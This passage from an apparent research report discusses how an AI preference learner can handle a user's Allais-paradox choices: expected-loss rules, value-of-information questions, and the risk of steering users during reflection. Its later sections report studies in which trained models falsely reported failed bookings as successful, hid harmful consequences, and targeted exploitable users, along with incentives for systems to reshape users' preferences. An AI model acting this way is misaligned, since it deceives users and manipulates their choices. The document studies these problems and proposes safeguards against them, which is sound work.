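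## Choosing and asking when the target is uncertain

A system may have to choose between 1A and 1B for its user before it knows whether the user's risk weights are a value or an error. One cautious approach is to rank two options only when the user's choices never conflict about which is better.

### Ranking only what the user never reverses

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed this as a way to judge people's welfare from inconsistent choices. Under their rule, x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any admissible setting. A setting includes features such as the time of the choice, the layout of the information or an arbitrary number mentioned beforehand. These can affect what the person chooses but shouldn't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf.

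The rule treats whole lotteries as options and doesn't require choices between them to satisfy any axiom, so the Allais pattern is not a conflict in itself. If the user takes 1A and 2B however the system presents the pairs, the rule ranks 1A above 1B and 2B above 2A. But if the user takes 2B when shown a plain list of probabilities and 2A when shown the ticket table, neither option ranks above the other, and the system may choose either.

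Bernheim and Rangel prove that the ranking has no cycles and that no other rule can rank more options without sometimes overruling a choice the person made in an admissible setting. However, adding settings can only remove rankings. Suppose a user prefers 1A but picks 1B by accident 5% of the time. After 20 presentations, there is a 64% chance that they have picked 1B at least once, which is enough to leave pair 1 unranked.

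The learner can recover a ranking by excluding settings in which the user misunderstood the options. In Bernheim and Rangel's example, someone chooses x after hearing both options described, but chooses y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read the writing, the choice of x is the better guide. Similarly, if the user can't work out from the plain list how likely 2B is to pay, the learner can exclude that setting and rank 2A above 2B. If the ticket table caused the confusion, the learner can exclude the table instead and rank 2B above 2A. The learner therefore has to check the user's understanding in both settings, including the one that gave the answer the learner's designer expected.

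These checks may not exclude many choices. When Bernheim and colleagues had people describe lotteries just before choosing between them, 11% of the descriptions contained errors. Paying people only if they described the lotteries correctly reduced the error rate from 13% to 9%. Incorrect descriptions took 65 seconds on average and correct ones took 45, so a learner can't find confused users just by looking for hurried answers.

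Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice in an excluded setting that conflicts with choices in the remaining settings. A user who understands the odds but squares probabilities in every layout makes no mistakes by this definition, so the system should choose 1A. A designer who thinks that even a stable pattern might be a distortion needs another method.

### Weighing the possible losses

The system could give each reading of the user a probability and choose the option with the smaller expected loss. Suppose it has narrowed the possibilities to the risk-attitude and distortion readings, both of which set u($5m) at 2. If the risk weighting is a value, 1A is worth 1 and 1B is worth 0.9901, so taking 1B loses 0.0099. If the weighting is an error, 1B is worth 1.09, so taking 1A loses 0.09. With a probability p that the weighting is a value, 1A is the better choice when

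p × 0.0099 > (1 − p) × 0.09,

which means that p must be above about 0.90. A system that is 80% sure that the user's caution is a value would therefore still take 1B. In pair 2, it would take 2B whatever the value of p, because both readings favour it.

Adding the rounding reading does little to strengthen the case for 1A. If all three readings are equally likely, the system chooses 1B, even though two of them favour 1A. 1A is the better choice only if the distortion reading has a probability below about 8%, assuming the other two are equally likely.

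These results depend on comparing utilities across readings. The figure of 0.90 comes from measuring each lottery by the utility of a guaranteed outcome that the user would find equally good. We could instead measure losses by the equivalent change in the chance of winning $1 million. On the distortion reading, a loss of 0.09 is always worth nine percentage points. But on the risk-attitude reading, the value of a percentage point depends on the starting chance. Losing 0.0099 is as bad as going from a guaranteed $1 million to a 99.5% chance of it, or from a 10% chance to no chance.

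| Measure of the loss | Wrongly taking 1B | Wrongly taking 1A | 1A is better if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of an equally good certain outcome | 0.0099 | 0.09 | 90% |
| Chance of $1 million, starting from certainty | 0.5 points | 9 points | 95% |
| Chance of $1 million, ending at no chance | 10 points | 9 points | 47% |

The last measure is the least natural, since nobody facing pair 1 is close to having no chance of winning. But the system can't rule it out from the user's choices, because multiplying every utility in one reading by the same number leaves that reading's predictions unchanged. The system could avoid the comparison by following the more probable reading, but it would then ignore how much the user could lose if that reading were wrong.

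A reasonable defence of the 90% threshold is that the two readings agree on how good each prize is. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend representing utilities separately from attitudes to risk, because two people can make the same choice for different reasons, as Buchak's Alice and Bob did. We can then hold the utilities of the prizes fixed and change only the risk weights. This defence is less convincing for a user who dislikes exposure to risk itself, because the utilities of the prizes don't include that dislike.

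The system also has to decide how cautious to be about its own uncertainty. Option 1A is worth 1 on both readings, while the value of 1B depends on which reading is correct. If the system squared the probability of the better result here too, it would choose 1A whenever p was above about 69%. But this assumes that the user's caution is worth copying, and the system is unsure whether it is.

### Which question to ask

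A simpler display, such as the ticket table, is a good test for rounding because it makes 2A's extra winning ticket easy to see. Repeating both choices on another day tests for noise, since someone who picks at random will give the same two answers only a quarter of the time. But neither test helps much to distinguish a risk attitude from a stable distortion.

The system can separate those two readings by asking about the rule. It could explain that one rule uses the stated probabilities and leads to 1B and 2B, while the other gives more weight to bad outcomes and leads to 1A and 2B. After checking that the user understands both, it would ask which one they want it to follow. The answer is still imperfect evidence, partly because the system's explanation can influence it.

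The system can also learn from decisions the user makes anyway. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, showed that decisions made under uncertainty can reveal preferences that decisions with known outcomes do not. Nobody would quarantine a traveller known to be healthy, but when a traveller has symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the official weighs the harm of confining a healthy person against the harm of releasing a sick one. An official who minimises expected harm quarantines everyone whose probability of illness is above some threshold. By Laidlaw and Russell's formula, about 74 decisions are enough to find that threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, if the probabilities of illness are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

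Their method can still work when people decide badly in certain ways, for example when a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. But it assumes people maximise expected utility, and Laidlaw and Russell leave prospect theory to future work. A learner using this method on our user's choices between a certain $1 million and various chances of $5 million would set u($5m) at about 1.41 instead of 2, however many choices it was given.

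### When a question is worth its cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a standard formula for deciding whether to ask a question:

value of a question = Σ P(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

Here V is the expected utility of the best available option given what the system believes, and P(y) is the probability of answer y. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. The system asks only if the question's value outweighs the user's time and effort.

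Suppose the system asks the user which rule to follow, and everyone with a settled risk attitude chooses to keep the risk weights, as do 20% of people with a distortion (the same guess as before for people who pass a check of their understanding). The table shows the value of asking in pair 1, using the 90% threshold and a scale on which $1 million is worth 1.

| Probability of a settled attitude | Best choice now | Ask once | Ask twice | Perfect answer |
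|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1B | 0 | 0.0032 | 0.0050 |
| 80% | 1B | 0.0043 | 0.0072 | 0.0079 |
| 95% | 1A | 0.0036 | 0.0043 | 0.0045 |

If the system starts at 50%, asking once is worthless because one answer can't change its choice. An answer in favour of the risk weights raises the probability of a settled attitude to 83%, and the system still takes 1B. A second answer in their favour raises it to 96%, and the system takes 1A. This assumes that the two answers are independent, but someone who was confused the first time may be confused in the same way again, so asking twice is probably worth less than the table shows.

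The method that Dong and colleagues tested looks only one question ahead. In the 50% case, it would calculate that the first question is worth nothing and choose 1B, even though asking two questions could change the decision. A designer could fix this by having the system evaluate the two questions together.

Whether the system should ask also depends on the stakes. At 80%, asking once is worth 0.43% of the utility of $1 million, which justifies a few minutes of the user's time. If the prizes were $10 and $50 with the same relative utilities, the question would be worth about 4 cents, and the system should choose without asking.

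### Evidence from systems that ask

*AssistanceZero* (2025) explains that training a model to produce highly rated single responses, as common methods do, discourages it from asking clarifying questions. Its alternative is to train assistants using assistance games, in which a person and an AI system share a reward function that the system doesn't know at first. This gives the system a reason to find out what the person wants, but it still needs an accurate model of human behaviour to interpret what the person does.

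Calculating the value of questions works well in tests where the user's goal has a clear answer. Dong and colleagues tried their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, and it matched or beat the best manually tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to household tasks with simulated users. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. General reasoning models asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased, so longer reasoning alone may not make a system ask when it should.

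*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) measures the value of a question exactly by turning each decision into an optimisation problem. A solver calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan, and the test includes control facts that change nothing. This is a good way to test whether a system asks for the right facts. It wouldn't work for the user's risk weights, because someone would have to specify in the solver whether those weights are an error.

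### Letting the user choose the rule

If the user picks a rule for the system to follow, the system doesn't have to settle that question. But Bernheim and Rangel deny that such a choice has special authority as evidence of welfare. A choice between ways of choosing is still made in a particular setting. To show that it should override the original choices, we would need a further choice between the two, and so on without end.

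This objection is strong against treating the user's rule as proof of what is best for them, but much weaker against treating it as an instruction. A client who tells a broker to buy only bonds has authorised those purchases, whether or not bonds are best for the client. The system should still show the user what each rule would pick in both pairs before they decide, because people in experiments with real money often endorsed an axiom and then broke it.

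A user's instructions may also differ from their choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that some users might want an AI agent to do "as I say, not as I do". Someone who takes 1A and 2B could ask the system to ignore their risk weights because they expect to regret their own caution. A system that learned only from their choices would copy the caution they asked it to ignore.

The instruction should specify where it applies, because language models tend to apply instructions too broadly. For investments made over many years, it should also specify whether to judge each choice separately or all of them together.

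Developers can limit the choice of rules without taking it away. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare developers to financial advisers, who can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency but don't have to help.

### Advising and acting

An adviser can explain both rules and leave the decision to the user, so its uncertainty does less harm. A system that acts has to choose between 1A and 1B even if the user has given no instruction. At 80%, the expected-loss calculation is a reason to recommend 1B but a poor reason to replace the user's 1A without asking. The result depends on a comparison of utilities that the user never made, and it reverses under one of the three measures in the table.

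Asking first matters less when mistakes are easy to undo. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed for users who correct the system after it acts, and under their method, asking a question often had no added value. A system could similarly book a refundable flight and change it if the user objected.

In pair 1, the system could provisionally select 1B and tell the user before the draw. But a user who squares probabilities would switch back to 1A whether the squaring was a value or a distortion, so the switch would restore their choice without helping the system learn which reading was right. The user would also have to see the message before the draw, because the choice is final after that. If the user doesn't reply, the system should keep 1A.

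## When the AI system guides the reflection

A preference learner that asks its user to reconsider also chooses which arguments to present, what order to ask questions in and when to stop. These decisions can determine the answer it records. Someone with only a vague idea of how much better $5 million would be than $1 million could end one conversation with 1A and 2A and another with 1B and 2B. Both pairs satisfy expected utility theory, so checking the final choices for consistency would not reveal that they depended on how the system ran the conversation.

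### How one user can reach either answer

Suppose the user starts with 1A and 2B. The table shows two ways to run the conversation.

| Part of the conversation | Towards 1A and 2A | Towards 1B and 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Without the shared tickets, both pairs offer $1 million on eleven tickets or $5 million on ten | 1B has expected winnings $390,000 higher than 1A |
| Choice offered for revision | 2B | 1A |
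| Wording of the axiom | If avoiding one losing ticket matters in pair 1, it matters in pair 2 | If one more losing ticket is acceptable in pair 2, it is acceptable in pair 1 |
| Default if the user doesn't answer | Change 2B to 2A | Change 1A to 1B |
| Repetition | Ask again until the user takes 2A | Ask again until the user takes 1B |

The arguments in both columns are accurate, so checking for false statements would reveal no problem with either conversation. The choice of argument matters, since Humphrey and Kruse's arguments moved some people towards expected utility and others away from it. But the other details may matter as much.

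If the user can revise only 2B, everyone who revises ends up with 1A and 2A, and the learner infers that u($5m) is below 1.1. If the user can revise only 1A, the learner infers that u($5m) is above 1.1. This difference can affect later advice, such as whether to keep a certain $1 million or take an 80% chance of $5 million. Benjamin and colleagues reduced this problem by also letting students keep both choices or switch both.

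The system's default can affect the result just as much. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, people changed their choices to fit the independence axiom in 34% of violations, dropped the axiom in 16%, and left the conflict unresolved in 47%. If people had behaved the same way with a system that treated inaction as agreement to follow the axiom, it would have recorded 81% of violations as corrections. If the system had instead treated inaction as rejection of the axiom, it would have recorded 63% as rejections.

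Repeated requests can produce consistent choices even from a user who never finds the argument convincing. Suppose that each time the system asks, there is a 10% chance that the user gives in or clicks carelessly. If the system asks only while the choices conflict, they have a 65% chance of being consistent after ten requests. The record would look like gradual learning, even though the system had just stopped asking once it got a consistent answer.

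### Why a system might gain from changing its user

This steering can happen without anyone intending it, because a learner's score may improve when its user becomes easier to predict. Suppose training scores the learner by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice the user then made. If the user keeps taking 1A and 2B, a noisy-rational model can do no better than give each choice a probability of 50%, which scores −0.69 per choice. If the user switches permanently to either 1A and 2A or 1B and 2B, the model can predict both choices almost perfectly and score close to 0. The score therefore favours whichever change is easier to bring about, whether or not it suits the user.

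A learner that only fits a fixed record of past choices has no such incentive, because it cannot change those choices. The incentive arises when training rewards the system for predicting later choices that its messages can influence. It also depends on how the system models the user. A learner that allows for probability weighting can already predict 1A and 2B, so it gains nothing by changing a user who makes those choices every time.

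Scoring the system on the user's satisfaction creates a different incentive. If a user squares probabilities and assigns $5 million a value of 2, they value option 2B at 0.02. If the system talks them out of squaring, they value the same lottery at 0.20. A system scored on this value would increase its score tenfold without changing what the user might win.

Early work on such incentives concerned recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users whose tastes changed with what they saw. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove the users' tastes towards a single point, where they were easier to satisfy. A recommender that considered only the next click did this less. The researchers then penalised a recommender for moving tastes away from where they would have gone if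 users had seen random recommendations. In the simulation, this avoided the manipulation and still produced engagement. For an adviser on the Allais problem, a similar baseline might be a system that picks its arguments and questions at random.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, asked what an AI system should maximise when it can change the person who judges it. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. His ratings add up to zero after two conspiracy theories and to more than zero from the third onwards, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him.

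"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. In pair 2, a system that judges everything by the user's initial preferences would keep 2B even if the user later wanted to correct a rounding error. Using the final preferences instead rewards the system for talking the user into whatever preferences it can best satisfy. A stricter objective allows only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the user could have. A user who squares probabilities prefers 2B and one who has accepted Savage's correction prefers 2A, so this objective would not let the system switch the choice from 2B to 2A.

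Another of the eight objectives uses one privileged set of preferences, such as the user's preferences after correction for biases. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone must first decide which preferences to privilege. Savage and Allais disagreed about that choice, so the objective can't settle their dispute.

Later experiments showed that training can produce manipulation in language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, using ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another task, it learned to leave out the harmful consequences of actions that users were considering. Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded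 harmful advice, the model learned to recognise those users and treated the others normally.

The researchers built the simulated users to reward such behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would occur with real users, only that a system can behave well on average and still exploit a few people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a slower version, "preference laundering", in which a system's objectives become part of what its users want.

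Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue more broadly in *Constructive Alignment* that people form preferences partly through interaction, including when they answer questions meant to measure those preferences, so developers should govern how a system changes its users over time. They want those changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. In the Allais problem, coherence alone gives little guidance, since choosing 1A with 2A is as coherent as choosing 1B with 2B. A user might also endorse either pair after a conversation that led to it.

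### How strongly AI systems influence people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI systems can out-persuade people, from four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

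This advantage seems to come from how much information the systems can deliver. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Again compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. But the effects faded. Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their ratings had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on a new donation. If a learner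 recorded people's views immediately after such conversations, most of the change it recorded would be temporary.

Hackenburg and colleagues had instructed their AI systems to persuade. Ordinary advice may have much less effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Those who first talked to ChatGPT chose to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 without advice. These differences could be due to chance, but an effect of a few pounds is also possible. Yet participants rated ChatGPT as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, so a user's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to how much it has influenced them.

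Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 30 tasks, including dividing money between savings and a fund and naming a fair price for a lottery. Each of 1,510 people said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions with a chatbot and others without one. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together on average across the tasks.

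If cautious users and bold users give more similar answers after talking to the same AI system, that should reassure anyone worried that agreeable chatbots push people to extremes. But a system that learns preferences from those answers may conclude that the users' preferences were similar all along. The conversations might have helped people notice what they had overlooked, or might have given them all the same advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people became more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which supports the first explanation for those tasks. In tasks that depended on preferences, the researchers could measure only an increase in confidence.

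Some experiments involve choices closer to the ones in this problem. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) has people in South Korea divide a pension between investments, see an AI recommendation and then revise their division. One OpenAI model recommends aggressive portfolios and another recommends conservative ones, so the choice of model determines how much risk the advice favors. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people gave up a guaranteed reward in 27% of cases when told that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 11% when nobody had made a prediction. That experiment used scenarios based on Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction affects the prize, so it is only indirect evidence about advice.

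Searches found no experiments from 2025 or 2026 in which a language model tried to persuade people to follow or reject the axioms of expected utility. The evidence from politics and charity shows that an AI system can be very persuasive, but not that it could talk a user out of choosing 2B.

### Measuring how much the argument matters

A developer could measure this directly. Take users who all chose 1A and 2B, randomly assign them to see the arguments in one column of the earlier table or the other, and keep everything else in the conversation the same. Then calculate

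gap = |share ending with 2A after the arguments for 2A − share ending with 2A after the opposing arguments|.

Suppose 60% of the first group and 20% of the second end with 2A. The 40-point gap means that at least 40% of users would have made a different final choice in pair 2 if they had seen the other arguments. The share could be as high as 80%, because some people may react against whichever argument they see, and their changes would partly cancel out other people's in the averages. A similar calculation for 1A would show how much the arguments affect pair 1.

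Existing experiments provide only rough examples. Humphrey and Kruse showed people arguments against their own first choices, so the groups who read each argument already differed. Kuzmics and colleagues instead assigned opposing videos at random. When the coin bet was available, the share of people betting on white differed by 12 percentage points between the two groups, but with about 50 people in each, that difference could easily be chance.

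A large gap shows that the learner cannot treat the answer to a one-sided conversation as a settled preference. It does not prove manipulation, since one argument may have given users information that the other left out. Even a small gap does not prove that the conversations are safe, because both might use the same slanted default, which would affect both groups equally. The developer therefore needs to vary the other details between the two groups as well.

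An average can also hide a large effect on a few vulnerable users. If the arguments change the choices of 2% of users by 50 percentage points and don't affect anyone else, the overall gap is only one point. Reliably detecting that gap would take about 39,000 users in each group, if around half would choose 2A anyway. The developer would do better to look separately at users who seem easily led or who depend heavily on the system.

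### Safeguards and their limits

The most obvious safeguard is to show both sides. For 1A and 2B, the system would give the reasons for changing either choice and Allais's reasons for keeping both. The two presentations should be similar in length and number of claims, since the number of claims predicted persuasion well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Arguments of equal length can still differ in quality, and a fair presentation doesn't have to leave users evenly divided.

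Randomising the order of the arguments and choices prevents one order from biasing the results for a whole group, but it doesn't protect the individual user. If someone tends to accept the last argument they read, what the system records about them depends on chance. The system could ask again in the opposite order and treat the choice as unsettled if the answer changes.

Placebo prompts ask people to reconsider choices that are already consistent. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study changed only 1.9% of these choices, compared with 46.0% of conflicting ones. But a user who sees two conflicting choices may still guess that they are expected to make the choices consistent. A better test for this would use choices that conflict with an unappealing rule, like Nielsen and Rehbeck's control axioms.

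The system should also let the user leave the conflict unresolved. Offering this option may not be enough, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people suspend judgement less often when they have AI advice. Paying them for accuracy did not fully reverse this. The experiments used questions with correct answers, so the effect might differ for choices about risk. A cautious design would let users record that they are unsure before they see any advice.

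A delayed retest can separate lasting changes from temporary ones. The system should ask again without repeating the argument or showing the user their last answer. Even then, the answers may not be independent if the user has talked to the system in the meantime. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) makes the general point that repeated choices may reflect earlier exposure as well as an existing preference. A retest is also too late if the system has already exchanged 2B for 2A and someone has drawn the ticket.

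Outside auditors can run the randomised test without a stake in the result. They should also keep some choices out of the system's training and conversations, so that it can't improve its score by influencing those choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes a related precaution in an experiment where AI agents predicted people's choices between lotteries. The researchers didn't tell participants that some of their choices would be used to test the agents, in case participants tried to match the predictions.

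Auditors need to study real conversations as well as the system's answers to standard questions. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials, but the amounts it suggested to people in conversation averaged £36.70. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of flattery and toxicity. Adding safety training improved the test results but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

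### Whether explaining an error respects the user

A critic could say that this caution is condescending. If the user took 2B because they overlooked the difference between 10% and 11%, a friend who noticed would tell them. A system that kept quiet to avoid influencing them would leave them with a choice they might regret. Benjamin and colleagues' method rests on a similar idea, that reconsidered choices are closer to what people would prefer after full deliberation and without errors. Carroll and colleagues also accept that some influence is desirable, since people use educational assistants to change.

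The critic is right about anything the user can check. The system should say that 2A wins on eleven tickets and 2B on ten, and that no expected utility function fits choosing both 1A and 2B. If the system adds that the user must therefore change one of these choices, it assumes the axiom that Allais rejected. If it says the user should change 2B, it also assumes a value for u($5m). A user can reasonably welcome the facts and still want to make those judgements alone.

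A system that stays silent also influences the user. Kanwal and Tran argue that a system that structures an interaction is never neutral, and the user in this example may have picked 2B partly because they saw a list of probabilities instead of a ticket table. So the system has good reason to explain the conflict, say that people resolve it in either direction or choose to keep it, and ask what the user wants to do. It should also keep the explanation short and let the user set the pace, because a long stream of claims can persuade people even when the claims are wrong.
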